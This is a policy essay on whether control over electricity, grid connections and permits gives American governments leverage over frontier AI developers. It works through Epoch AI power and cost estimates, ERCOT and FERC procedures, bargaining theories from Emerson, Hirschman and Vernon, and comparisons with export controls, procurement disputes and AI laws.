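# Electricity, grid access and permits as sources of government control over frontier AI developers

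## How an AI data center gets electricity, and whose approval it needs

A data center is one or more buildings full of computers, with the electrical and cooling equipment needed to run them. Frontier AI developers (companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI that train the most capable general AI models) need data centers with hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The largest of these sites now need about as much electricity as one large nuclear reactor produces. The United States has more large AI sites than any other country, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing. No single American office can approve the power supply for a site that large. A county board, a state utility commission, an environmental agency and the regional grid operator may all have to agree. Writers on AI policy disagree about whether these approvals give governments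 control over AI development, or only over where data centers are built and who pays for the power lines.

### Power, energy and the arithmetic of one site

Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, and energy is the total it uses over time. Engineers measure power in watts. A thousand watts make a kilowatt (kW), a million make a megawatt (MW), and a thousand megawatts make a gigawatt (GW). A machine that draws one megawatt for an hour uses one megawatt-hour of energy. Seattle uses about nine million megawatt-hours a year, an average draw of one gigawatt, according to the notes to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

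The demand of an AI site starts with a single chip. The usual one is a graphics processing unit (GPU) from NVIDIA, though Google and Amazon also design their own. NVIDIA lists a maximum draw of 700 watts for its Hopper generation, 1,200 watts for the Blackwell generation that followed, and 1,400 watts for the later Blackwell Ultra. The rest of the building adds to that. Epoch AI estimates that the other parts of the server (ordinary processors, memory, links between chips) multiply the chip's draw by 1.53, that switches and management computers outside the server multiply the result by 1.14, and that cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply it again by 1.4 when the site runs at its peak. For one Blackwell chip:

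1,200 W × 1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 ≈ 2,930 W

So 50,000 of these chips need about 146 MW, and 400,000 need about 1.17 GW.

The campus that the company Crusoe is building at Abilene, Texas, gives a rough check on the multiplication. It is part of OpenAI's Stargate program, and Oracle supplies the chips that OpenAI uses there. Crusoe (2025) announced eight buildings, each for up to 50,000 Blackwell chips, and a total capacity of 1.2 GW, which is very close to the result of the multiplication. (Crusoe actually wrote "50,000 NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s" per building. An NVL72 is a rack of 72 chips, so read literally, one building would need more than ten gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* takes such phrases to mean single chips.) Epoch AI also compared six estimates of the power each Abilene building needs, which ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. The match is slightly weaker evidence than it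 looks, because Epoch AI took its server and equipment factors from the same family of NVIDIA systems, and some of the six estimates come from its own models.

Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, and xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis are both larger than Abilene. In late November 2026, Epoch AI put the computing equipment alone at 1,037 MW at New Carlisle, 946 MW at Colossus 2 and 824 MW at Abilene. Cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50 percent, so each site needs roughly a gigawatt or more at full load.

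AI data centers do not run at full load all year, because chips sit idle or go down for maintenance. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is 60 to 80 percent of capacity. At that rate, a 1.2 GW campus uses about 6.3 to 8.4 million megawatt-hours a year, slightly less than Seattle. But the lines and power plants that serve it must be able to supply the full 1.2 GW whenever the site needs it, so applications, studies and contracts use megawatts rather than megawatt-hours.

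More efficient chips have not made AI data centers smaller so far. NVIDIA says each generation of its chips does more computing per megawatt, and developers have used the gain to do more computing. The most power that computing equipment at any one AI site can draw has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, a vendor specification for NVIDIA's newest generation, fits 1,152 chips into 5 MW, or 4.3 kW per chip. At that rate, a gigawatt would run about 230,000 chips.

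The chips in a training run exchange data constantly, so engineers pack them close together, which concentrates the demand for electricity in one place. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws over 100 kW, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. A company can spread one training run over several sites to use spare power wherever it finds it, but longer links bring more points of failure, and each extra site needs its own approvals. In *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Epoch AI guessed that training at a single site would stay the norm for another two years, but called this far from clear. If a developer can split its work among five counties in five states, a government refusal in one of them hurts it less.

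### From a plot of land to a live connection

An American project goes through roughly seven stages, and several of them usually run at once.

An AI data center first needs land, and a town council or county board decides whether its zoning rules allow a data center on the plot, and on what terms. Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026), a lawyers' briefing on federal permitting legislation, says that building a data center depends first on community support, and then on state and local zoning, siting and permits. Lordstown, Ohio, has banned future data centers, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. Senator Tim Kaine of Virginia said in FOX 5 DC's *Trump signs energy permitting overhaul into law* that several counties around Washington had moved toward moratoriums (temporary halts) or tighter limits. A local refusal applies only within that locality's borders, so a builder with time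 to spare can try the next county.

The builder also asks a utility for service. For a very large load, the utility has to involve the grid operator, which runs a region's high-voltage system and power market. In most of Texas, this is the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). Under ERCOT's instructions for loads of 75 MW or more, the customer sends its forms to the transmission company that owns the local wires, which sends the project's data on to ERCOT. In 2026, the customer's main forms were due on 10 July and the transmission company's on 24 July. A project could therefore lose its place because the utility was slow, even if the utility never refused service.

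The next step is the interconnection study, in which engineers model how the new load would affect the grid. ERCOT used to study large loads one by one. On 18 June 2026 the Public Utility Commission of Texas, the state's electricity regulator, approved a group study called Batch Zero. *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (The Energy Mag, 2026) reports that ERCOT intends to use the study to determine how much new demand the grid can reliably absorb, where that demand can go and which transmission lines need work. ERCOT may therefore tell a builder that it can have part of the power now and the rest only after new lines are ready. A builder can also bargain by agreeing to curtailment, which means ERCOT can order it to cut its use when local lines run short of capacity. Utility Dive reported that Batch Zero has a path for such customers. Engineers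 call this non-firm service, as opposed to firm service, which is a right to power at all times.

If the study shows that the grid needs a new substation or line, somebody has to build it, and the builder of a transmission line usually needs the state to approve the route. The state can refuse or reroute the line, and landowners can fight it. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) makes new data centers pay the cost of the added demand or build their own supply. The White House announced in *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026) that the president signed the act on 3 December 2026.

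A service contract sets the terms on which a data center gets electricity. State commissions regulate retail electricity, so they can hold up a contract or require changes to it. On 5 November 2026, the staff of the Texas commission proposed a standard agreement for large loads, according to National Law Review. The customer would pay the full cost of its own connection, a nonrefundable contribution toward the transmission equipment that joins it to the grid, and a minimum bill based on the peak demand in its contract. It would have to disclose its energy and water use and allow audits by the commission's staff and ERCOT, the grid operator. In some circumstances, ERCOT could give the customer's transmission capacity to someone else. None of the reported terms concern what the data center's computers are used for.

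Generating power on site involves environmental agencies. Almost every data center keeps diesel generators for emergencies and normally needs an air permit for them. The federal Clean Air Act puts heavy permitting requirements on a facility that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year, and Epoch AI calculates that gigawatt-scale diesel generation might reach that limit in a few hours. Diesel can therefore cover an outage but cannot be the main supply. Gas turbines can be the main supply, but they need air permits too. The Abilene project applied in January 2025 to build a 360.5 MW gas plant. Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on large computing sites, describes the plant as backup without a grid connection, while Epoch AI says the campus runs on its own gas at first and turns to the grid as it grows. The builder needs the permit in either case. Local authorities may also require water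 permits, and an on-site reactor would need a federal license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. How much these permits restrain a developer depends on enforcement. Epoch AI notes that xAI may have installed gas turbines before it had permits for them.

The last stage is energization, when the utility and the grid operator let power flow. National Law Review notes that "a permit to build is not a connection to the grid." In November 2026, for example, Texas's environmental agency resumed issuing permits for data centers while a separate halt to large grid connections apparently stayed in force. A halt this late in the process is expensive because a site earns nothing without electricity, and Epoch AI estimates its capital cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, including $26 billion for servers and networks. An official who can only delay a project may therefore have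 nearly as much bargaining power as one who can refuse it.

The whole sequence can be quick. Construction at Abilene began in June 2024, and Crusoe (2025) reported that the first two buildings had power within a year.

### Who has authority over what

American law divides authority over electricity between the federal government and the states. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales, in which power companies sell to one another. GAO, the audit office of Congress, wrote in 2003 that the states have authority over retail rates, local distribution, and the construction and siting of power plants and transmission lines. FERC generally lacks authority over areas served by municipal utilities, most cooperatives and federally owned utilities. The Tennessee Valley Authority is a federally owned utility whose territory includes Memphis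 and therefore Colossus 2.

A data center that buys electricity for its own use is a retail customer, however big it is, so states have regulated its connection to the grid. Federal regulators are now taking a larger role. In June 2026 FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for large loads, and Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom* points out that FERC had never before asserted jurisdiction over retail load interconnections.

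ERCOT was not among the six. FERC's stated reason is that ERCOT's transmission grid lies wholly within Texas and has no synchronous connection to the rest of the country. On a synchronous grid, the alternating current from every generator rises and falls in step, so power supplied at one end can serve demand at the other. The eastern United States, the West and ERCOT each have their own synchronous grid. Transmission wholly within ERCOT therefore falls outside sections 203, 205 and 206 of the Federal Power Act. Sections 205 and 206 are FERC's main tools because they let it review the rates and terms that utilities file and replace those it finds unjust.

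Texas does exchange some power with its neighbors, over direct-current ties that carry electricity without synchronizing the two grids. These ties have not ended the exemption because FERC ordered the northern and eastern ties under sections 210 and 211 of the same act, and Congress provided that a company that complies with such an order does not come under FERC's jurisdiction for any other purpose (FERC, 2007). Texas officials try to protect the exemption. E&E News' *In Texas, specter of FERC jurisdiction stirs concern* reported a memo in which the chairwoman of the Texas commission warned that "commingling of power" with the rest of the country could bring in federal jurisdiction through the Commerce Clause, which lets Congress regulate trade among the states.

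Texas also has 14 of the 96 large AI sites that Epoch AI tracks, more than any other state. For those on ERCOT's grid, the bodies that can refuse a connection answer to the state government rather than the federal government.

### Control over building and control over conduct

The approvals in this sequence let governments decide whether, where, when and at whose cost a company builds and powers a data center. A government can have extensive control over building without any control over conduct, meaning how a developer trains, tests, secures or releases its AI models. If a county rejects a data center campus, the developer has to train its next model elsewhere, and perhaps later, but the model may be exactly the same.

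To influence how AI developers behave as well as what gets built, a government would have to make its approval conditional on a promise about AI, for instance that outside experts will test a model before its release. There are three obstacles. First, an agency has to decide on the grounds its statute gives it, which are emissions for an air regulator and mostly rates and reliability for a utility commission, and it is hard to see where testing AI models would fit. Second, the applicant is often not the AI developer. Amazon owns the New Carlisle site and Crusoe is building the one in Abilene, so a permit condition would bind them and would reach Anthropic or OpenAI only through private leases and contracts, which are often secret. Third, approval happens once, so the government has less to offer or withhold after a site has power, unless the contract lets somebody cut the supply later.

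Governments can also be heavily involved in powering AI without controlling much of it. The Texas commission wrote new rules for large loads because requests were arriving and someone had to handle them. Other public bodies lend money or, like the Tennessee Valley Authority, supply electricity. They can withhold loans or electricity, but they may be less willing to do so because their money or equipment pays off only if the customer stays.

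Energy dependence here means a developer's need for electricity that it cannot easily get without a given government's consent. The answers to four questions determine whether a particular developer is dependent in this sense and whether that dependence amounts to control.

1. Does the developer need this electricity? It may be short of chips or money before it is short of power, or have room at sites that already run. In that case a refusal costs it little.

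2. Can it get power elsewhere? It might go to another county, another state or another country, or generate its own. ERCOT has said that a site with no grid connection at all would generally fall outside its interconnection process. The site would still need an air permit for its turbines.

3. Can the government lawfully and politically withhold it? A commission that turns down a project for a reason its statute does not recognize can expect to lose in court. A governor who wants the jobs and the tax revenue may never let it come to that.

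4. Can the government attach conditions about AI itself? A developer may need the connection badly, have nowhere else to go and face an official with every right to refuse, and the official may still have no lawful way to ask for anything except money, water data and a promise to switch off on hot afternoons.

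## The view that control of electricity gives governments control of developers

A commission that can ask a developer only for money and water data today could ask for more if its legislature rewrote the statute. The view that control of electricity gives governments control of developers starts from this possibility. On this view, a developer that needs a gigawatt of power will accept many conditions to get it, so a government that can refuse the power can set terms about AI models as well as power lines.

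### A site that is hard to hide, move or replace

Governments have trouble controlling AI models directly because anyone who has a trained model's file can copy it. Chips are harder to copy but small enough to smuggle. A data center campus like the one at Abilene is too big to copy or smuggle, and its builder has to describe it to a local government, a utility and a grid operator before it can get grid power. Epoch AI tracks dozens of large AI sites without any legal right to inspect them. But an electricity meter shows only how many megawatts a site draws, not which model the chips are training or whether they are training one at all.

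Much of the site also can't be moved. A company could ship the servers and networking equipment, but by Epoch AI's figures the other $12 billion of the cost per gigawatt goes mostly into things like buildings, cooling and electrical equipment. Shipping the servers helps only if another site has power ready for them, and even a project as quick as Abilene needed about a year to get its first power.

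A government cannot easily recover chips once it has allowed their export. Electricity, by contrast, has to be supplied continuously, and developers do not keep large reserves of it, so whoever controls the line can in principle stop the computers at any time.

The last premise is that governments would not need a new power to control developers, because companies already need government approval to build. An AI licensing agency, by contrast, would need staff, a budget and a new law before it could refuse a licence.

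These premises are mostly sound. The conclusion also requires an explanation of how one party's need gives another party power over it. Social scientists developed several such explanations long before gigawatt data centers existed.

### Dependence and power

The sociologist Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that power belongs to a relationship rather than to a person or group. It makes no sense to call somebody powerful without naming the people he has power over. Emerson wrote the idea as an equation:

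P(A over B) = D(B on A)

The power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A. B's dependence rises with how much B wants something that A can help or hinder, and falls as the same thing becomes easier to get elsewhere. Alternatives reduce dependence less when they are expensive or slow. A developer that could run a campus on its own gas turbines, but only at twice the price and a year late, still depends on the grid to some extent.

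Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, whether or not A ever tries. Texas has not asked developers about their models, but on this definition that does not show whether it could make them answer. Emerson accepted that power can be observed only when A demands something that B does not want to do, so the best evidence would be a case in which a government made a demand about AI and a developer gave way to get electricity.

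The equation also runs in the other direction. The government depends on the developer for whatever it wants from the project, and Emerson called the difference between the two dependences the power advantage. He listed four changes that would reduce an imbalance, and a developer could try all of them:

- It can want the thing less, for instance by finding ways to train good models with less computing.
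- It can cultivate other sources, such as a second state or its own power plant.
- It can make the government want the project more, with tax revenue, jobs and the prestige of hosting a famous company.
- It can join with other developers and refuse to build wherever a government imposes terms on AI, which leaves that government without another customer to turn to.

Governments can also form coalitions. Five counties competing for one campus are each in a weak position, but a state law that binds all five prevents the developer from playing them off against each other.

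The view about electricity depends largely on whether power over one thing extends to another. Emerson's definition of power allows this. He wrote that if A depends on B for love and respect, B might draw A into crime. But he treated authority, the power that comes with an office, as narrower. A dean can make a professor hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty supports the demand. If the dean ordered the professor to polish the dean's car, the faculty would side with the professor. A utility commission is in the dean's position. If it made a grid connection conditional on outside testing of AI models, the developer would go to court and probably find other officials on its side. A statute directing the commission to consider AI safety would change that, and the developer's need for electricity would then give the commission leverage over it.

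The economist Albert Hirschman had made a related argument about trade in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He argued that foreign trade strengthens a state in two ways. It supplies useful goods, including those needed for war, and it gives the state influence over trading partners who would suffer if it stopped trading with them. The second effect is strongest when the partner depends on the trade much more than the state does. Nazi Germany, for example, bought a large share of the exports of several small countries in southeastern Europe, while each of them supplied only a small share of Germany's imports. A threat to stop trading is effective against a partner that gains a lot from the trade and would need a long time to replace it.

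The comparison suggests measuring how much each side of an electricity deal depends on the other. If a developer has a third of its planned computing in one state, and the state gets a small fraction of its revenue from the developer, the state would lose less if the deal ended. The host county may be in the opposite position if the campus provides most of the county's property tax revenue.

### The half-built campus

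Dependence can also grow after a deal. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, studied cases where a company makes an investment that is worth much more to one particular partner than to anyone else. Once the company has spent the money, the partner can demand better terms, a danger economists call hold-up.

In their example, the owner of a printing press installs it for a publisher who has agreed to pay $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day, and moving it elsewhere would bring in the equivalent of $1,000 a day. A second publisher nearby would pay at most $3,500 a day.

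$5,500 − $1,500 − $1,000 = $3,000

$5,500 − $3,500 = $2,000

The first figure is the quasi-rent, which is what the owner earns above running costs and the value of the press elsewhere. The second is the part of the quasi-rent that the first publisher can take. The owner needed $5,500 to break even on the investment, but the publisher can cut his payment almost to $3,500 before the owner does better with the rival. Without a rival, the publisher could take the whole $3,000.

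A developer with a half-built campus is closer to the case with no rival. It could sell the buildings to another company, but the buyer would need the same grid connection from the same authorities. If the developer has spent half of the $12 billion that goes into the less movable parts of a one-gigawatt site, and the servers have not arrived, it has about $6 billion in a place worth little without electricity. An official could ask for a large concession before the developer would choose to walk away. Outside testing of a model would probably cost far less than $6 billion, so the developer might well agree to it. A long delay to a model's release could cost more, and the developer might then prefer to abandon the site.

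The developer would anticipate this. Klein and colleagues expected companies to protect themselves by owning both assets or signing long-term contracts, and to waste some money on standby facilities or avoid specialized investments altogether. A developer might build its own power plant, get a binding connection agreement before starting construction, or split its computing among several states. A government that used its position aggressively would give every developer a reason to take these precautions, which would weaken its next demand.

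The utility can suffer hold-up too. If it builds a substation for a campus and the customer leaves, other customers may have to pay for the substation. The Texas commission's staff proposed a nonrefundable contribution and a minimum bill for large loads, which would guard against that.

### Mines, factories and the obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), Raymond Vernon described a similar shift in relations between multinational companies and the countries where they invest. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) sets out his theory and reviews later tests of it. Before investing, the company can choose among several countries, so the host offers good terms. Once the company has sunk its money, the host can use the assets as leverage. The host may also come to think the company is earning too much, and local firms may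 learn to do the same work. The host then asks for higher taxes or other concessions and, in extreme cases, takes the property. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain because the original terms become outdated.

The model fitted the nationalizations of mines and oil fields in the early 1970s fairly well, but even in those industries some companies could defend themselves. When Chile nationalized its copper industry in 1971, the American company Kennecott got nearly full compensation because it had built alliances inside and outside the country. Anaconda, another American company, had no domestic allies and got nothing. In Canada, foreign oil companies defeated the government's National Energy Program by moving drilling rigs abroad, canceling new investments and getting help from the US government.

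Researchers who tested the model on manufacturing found much weaker results, especially in high-technology industries. Factories were often smaller and easier to move than mines, and host countries could not easily copy what the companies knew. A company that kept bringing new investment and technology also gave the host a reason to keep its word. Eden and colleagues report that Mexico's government was in its strongest position over foreign carmakers when they first wanted to enter the market. The carmakers gained bargaining power after they built ties with local suppliers and customers.

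An AI campus resembles both a mine and a high-technology factory, because its buildings and power lines cannot be moved but its chips, which make up most of the cost, can. A county that seized a campus could not make the next generation of chips, and it would probably never attract another campus. Outright seizure is very unlikely in the United States. A host is more likely to ask later for taxes, cheaper power for residents or money for roads. Vernon's last book, as described in *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden 2000), says that governments compete in "locational tournaments" to attract a plant and then ask its owner, "What have you done for me lately?" That question is usually about local benefits, and a county has less reason to use its influence to change how a developer tests its models.

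### Who makes the argument about AI

In his widely read essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that power is scarce, but he did not claim that American governments gain control over developers by granting it. He expected electricity to become the tightest limit on the supply of computing, and imagined a single training cluster of about 100 GW by 2030. He advised loosening American permitting rules and burning more natural gas so that companies could build faster. He also predicted that the federal government would take a leading part in AI development within a few years, but his reasons were competition with China and the danger that spies would steal the most advanced models.

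Aschenbrenner comes much closer to a theory of dependence when he discusses foreign hosts. He warned against building the largest clusters in Middle Eastern dictatorships, whose rulers could seize them. He wrote that even an unspoken threat to do so would give those rulers influence, and compared the risk to America's dependence on Middle Eastern oil in the 1970s. The argument is stronger abroad because the courts there give an American developer less protection, and an autocrat can act without a statute that mentions AI.

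*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, argues that governments can use computing power to govern AI because they can detect it, measure it and keep people from having it, and because a handful of companies control the supply of advanced chips. Governments can also detect and measure large-scale electricity use, and to a large extent they can deny power to someone who needs a gigawatt in one place. But many utilities and power plants can supply electricity, while very few factories can make the best AI chips. The paper therefore supports control through chips more strongly than control through the grid.

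Some legislators have gone further than either work, with bills that tie a halt in data-center construction to AI safety.

### After the power is on

The argument is weakest once a site is running. By then the developer normally has its permits and a service contract, and a government needs a lawful reason to cut it off. A host government may therefore have the most influence midway through a data center's construction and lose much of it once the site has power. Vernon, by contrast, expected a host's influence to grow as an investment aged.

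A contract does not remove the danger entirely. Klein and colleagues pointed out that a party can gain by threatening to break even an enforceable contract, because the other side loses money while the court decides. If $26 billion of servers lose their value evenly over five years, they lose about $14 million a day whether they run or not. An official who stopped the power for three months would impose a loss of about $1.3 billion, even if a judge later ruled against the official. But a utility that cuts off a paying customer also loses revenue, may owe damages, and would alarm other large customers in the state.

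Refusing a developer's next site is easier, and may matter more than it first appears. If the largest sites kept doubling in power every ten months, today's largest would have half the power of the largest site ten months from now, and a quarter of the power of the largest in twenty months. A developer that could keep its present sites but never build another would soon fall behind. It could replace its old chips with more efficient ones and do more computing with the same megawatts, but its competitors could buy the same chips.

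This view is weaker for new sites, because the developer has not yet invested in them and can make counties or states compete to offer the best terms. A government has the most influence when a developer wants to expand an existing campus, because the land, buildings and power lines are in place and a second gigawatt would be worth less anywhere else. A state could then make the expansion conditional on a promise about AI models, if its law allowed that, and could threaten to refuse a third gigawatt if the developer broke the promise.

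## The view that money, chips and law matter more than electricity

A threat to withhold electricity works only if losing it would hurt the developer. On the rival view, it would barely hurt a rich developer, because electricity is a small part of its budget and it can nearly always buy more at a higher price. On this view, governments that want to change a developer's behavior have to use other means, such as lending money, licensing chip exports, choosing whose models to buy, or passing laws about AI. The amount developers spend makes this plausible. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects America's biggest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, roughly 2 percent of the country's GDP.

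### What a year of electricity costs

Suppose a site has one gigawatt of computing equipment and costs the $38 billion that Amelia Michael and Epoch AI's Ben Cottier estimated in May 2026. To compare that with an electricity bill, one has to turn it into a yearly cost, much as a mortgage turns the price of a house into annual payments. If the interest rate is r and the asset lasts n years, the yearly payment is:

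capital × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Epoch AI multiplies the cost of servers and networks by 0.24 and the cost of the facility by 0.13. At 8 percent interest, those factors correspond to a life of slightly more than five years for the servers and networks and about twelve and a half years for the facility.

Servers and networks: $26 billion × 0.24 = $6.24 billion a year

Buildings and electrical equipment: $12 billion × 0.13 = $1.56 billion a year

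Total: $7.8 billion a year

A site that drew exactly one gigawatt all year would use 8.76 million megawatt-hours. At prices between $60 and $100 per megawatt-hour, the bill would be:

8.76 million × $60 = $0.53 billion

8.76 million × $100 = $0.88 billion

That is 7 to 11 percent of the yearly capital cost. A real site would probably use less electricity. Epoch AI assumes that the computers average 71 percent of their maximum draw and that cooling and other overhead add 14 percent, which gives about 7.1 million megawatt-hours a year. At $83.40 per megawatt-hour, an average industrial price in the states where developers are building, the bill is $0.59 billion a year. Epoch AI estimates the site's total cost, including staff, maintenance and taxes, at about $8.5 billion a year, so electricity makes up about 7 percent.

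Other estimates of the construction cost lead to a similar conclusion. The research firm Bernstein put it at about $35 billion per gigawatt and NVIDIA at $50 to $60 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). If NVIDIA's figure is right, electricity would matter even less.

If a state doubled the price of power, the site's yearly cost would rise by about 7 percent. If it charged the developer $1 billion for new transmission lines, paid off at the same rate as the site's buildings, the cost would rise by $130 million a year, or 1.5 percent. The lifespan of the chips affects the yearly cost far more. Epoch AI calculates that the site would cost about $13 billion a year if its computing equipment lasted three years and $7 billion if it lasted seven, a difference of roughly ten times the yearly electricity bill. A developer that can tolerate that much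 uncertainty about its chips is unlikely to accept conditions on its models in exchange for a discount on power.

Cheap energy abroad does not seem to change this. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* compared a hypothetical 100 MW site in the United States with one in the United Arab Emirates and found similar total costs. It called the estimates provisional because little data was public.

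### What a month of delay costs

Now suppose the same site is finished, with all its servers installed, and the utility cannot connect it for another month.

$7.8 billion ÷ 12 = $650 million

The delay would cost more than $21 million a day. About $14 million of that is the servers' loss of value, as before, and the rest is interest and the cost of idle buildings. If the servers kept their full value during the delay, the only cost would be interest, about $250 million a month at 8 percent.

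A developer that learns of the delay early enough can send the servers to another site, if it has one with spare power. Then only the buildings and electrical equipment sit idle, which costs $130 million a month. A surprise delay can cost five times as much because the servers sit idle too. Large campuses also tend to open one building at a time, so a delay would rarely idle the full gigawatt.

Lost revenue gives a similar answer. The site has to earn about $8.5 billion a year, or $710 million a month, just to cover its costs, and a profitable site earns more. (It would be wrong to add the lost revenue to the cost of idle capital, because the revenue is what would have paid for the capital.)

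A month's electricity costs about $49 million. A month of delay once the servers are in place costs as much as thirteen months of electricity.

This greatly increases what a developer would pay to get power sooner. Leaving the capital idle for six months costs $3.9 billion, and the site would use about 35 million megawatt-hours over five years. Ignoring interest, the developer could pay an extra $110 per megawatt-hour over those five years, more than doubling the price of power, before waiting became the better choice. Energy Innovation's *Dodging the Firm Fixation for Data Centers and the Grid* reports the same pattern in the market, where owners of new data centers will pay more for power than existing customers do because their other capital costs are so high.

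So a government gets little influence from the price of power but may get a lot from its timing. Cheap electricity saves a developer a few percent of its costs, while connecting a finished campus six months earlier is worth billions of dollars to it if it has no other way to get power as soon.

### Loans, licenses, contracts and laws

Developers need outside money more than they used to. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. The lenders and shareholders who supply the rest are mostly private, so a government gains influence mainly where it is an investor itself, as with public loans for nuclear power or the stake that MGX, a state-backed fund in Abu Dhabi, took in Stargate. Even then, the developer may have other offers. In August, after studying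 Anthropic's plans, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more AI computing.

Taxes may give American states more influence than loans do. Epoch AI leaves sales tax out of its cost model because most states exempt data center equipment. A 6 percent tax on $26 billion of servers and networks would be about $1.6 billion, enough to pay for more than two and a half years of electricity. The developer would owe the tax again when it replaced the equipment. A legislature can usually attach conditions to a tax break more easily than a utility commission can to a grid connection. But the developer can decline the tax break or build in a state that asks for less.

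Export licenses control who can get advanced chips outside the United States. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November 2026 to stop companies in China and elsewhere from renting computing power abroad on chips they cannot lawfully import. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), a seller needs a license to supply chips to a data center anywhere that will give companies from Macau or any of 22 listed countries, including China and Russia, more computing power than about 750 NVIDIA H100 chips. Chip exporters, foreign chip factories and data centers must also check who owns or controls their customers. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reports that the rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

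Export officials can set rules for much smaller projects than grid operators do. 750 H100s draw about 1.3 MW under Epoch AI's multipliers for servers, cooling and losses, while ERCOT's instructions for large loads start at 75 MW. A company could hide 750 chips in an ordinary data center without any utility noticing, but it would still need a supplier for the chips.

The rule binds NVIDIA, the operators of foreign data centers and the customers who want the chips. It barely affects American developers at home, who need no export license to install chips in Texas. Even in the five newly listed countries, the rule exempts chips for American companies that meet reporting requirements. For Chinese developers, these controls probably matter more than electricity. Epoch AI estimated in November that Huawei's AI data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses Huawei's own Ascend chips, has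 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. This fits the claim that Chinese companies lack good chips more than they lack power, though one site cannot show what limits a whole country. Export controls therefore give the government strong control over who can train a frontier model, but much less over how an American company trains one.

Procurement gives a government influence over a company that wants its business, and lets it ask for terms about the model itself. The Pentagon asked to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons, and it kept those restrictions. The contract was worth up to $200 million, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). An idle one-gigawatt site costs its owner that much in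 about nine days.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and required military contractors to cut their commercial ties with the company. Judge Rita Lin wrote in March that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" instead, as The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reported. Read literally, Hegseth's order would have covered Amazon, which sells cloud computing to the Pentagon and owns the New Carlisle site that Anthropic uses. A purchasing rule could have cut Anthropic off from about a gigawatt of computing, even though no county or utility had refused it.

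Lin ruled in August that this designation was illegal. The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a different statute, and in September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the ruling allows the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their defense work, but does not bar the rest of the government from using it. Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, argued in late November that the court probably would.

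The dispute shows that a government can use its purchasing to pressure a developer. It is poor evidence that such pressure works, since Anthropic did not give way and the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on the model, not more. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which 17 former officials warned that no company could keep a promise to develop AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation." A government that can use electricity to make AI safer could also use it to press developers to weaken their safeguards.

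A law about AI binds the developer directly, whether or not it wants a government contract and no matter who owns its data centers. California's SB 53, for example, took effect on 1 January 2026. As signed, it requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on new models when they release them, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. These duties apply to a company based in San Francisco even if it trains its models in Texas.

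The penalties are small, though. California can collect at most $1 million per violation under SB 53, about what an idle one-gigawatt site costs its owner in an hour. A developer may obey for other reasons, such as its reputation or the risk of a stricter law, but the fine alone would not stop it from doing something it badly wanted to do.

Supporters of the electricity view could rightly answer that delaying a developer's grid connection would be a much better sanction, but this would require a new statute. A legislature willing to pass one could also regulate the developer directly and set a fine of $1 billion. The need for a new statute removes much of the apparent advantage of using permits that governments already issue. Electricity might still help with enforcement, particularly against a company that refused to pay, but the grid would be only one way for the legislature to use its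 power to make law.

### What money cannot buy at once

The reply to this view is that even a developer with plenty of money has to wait. *The economics behind data center growth* (2025), by the consulting firm CRA, says that energy may be a relatively small cost for a data center, but reports a wait of several years for a gas turbine. Developers plan to build gigawatt-scale data centers in two years or less, according to Epoch AI. A company that ordered a turbine on the day it started building could therefore finish the data center before the turbine arrived. It could pay another buyer for an earlier place in the manufacturer's schedule, but that buyer would then have to wait, and the total number of turbines produced that year would not increase.

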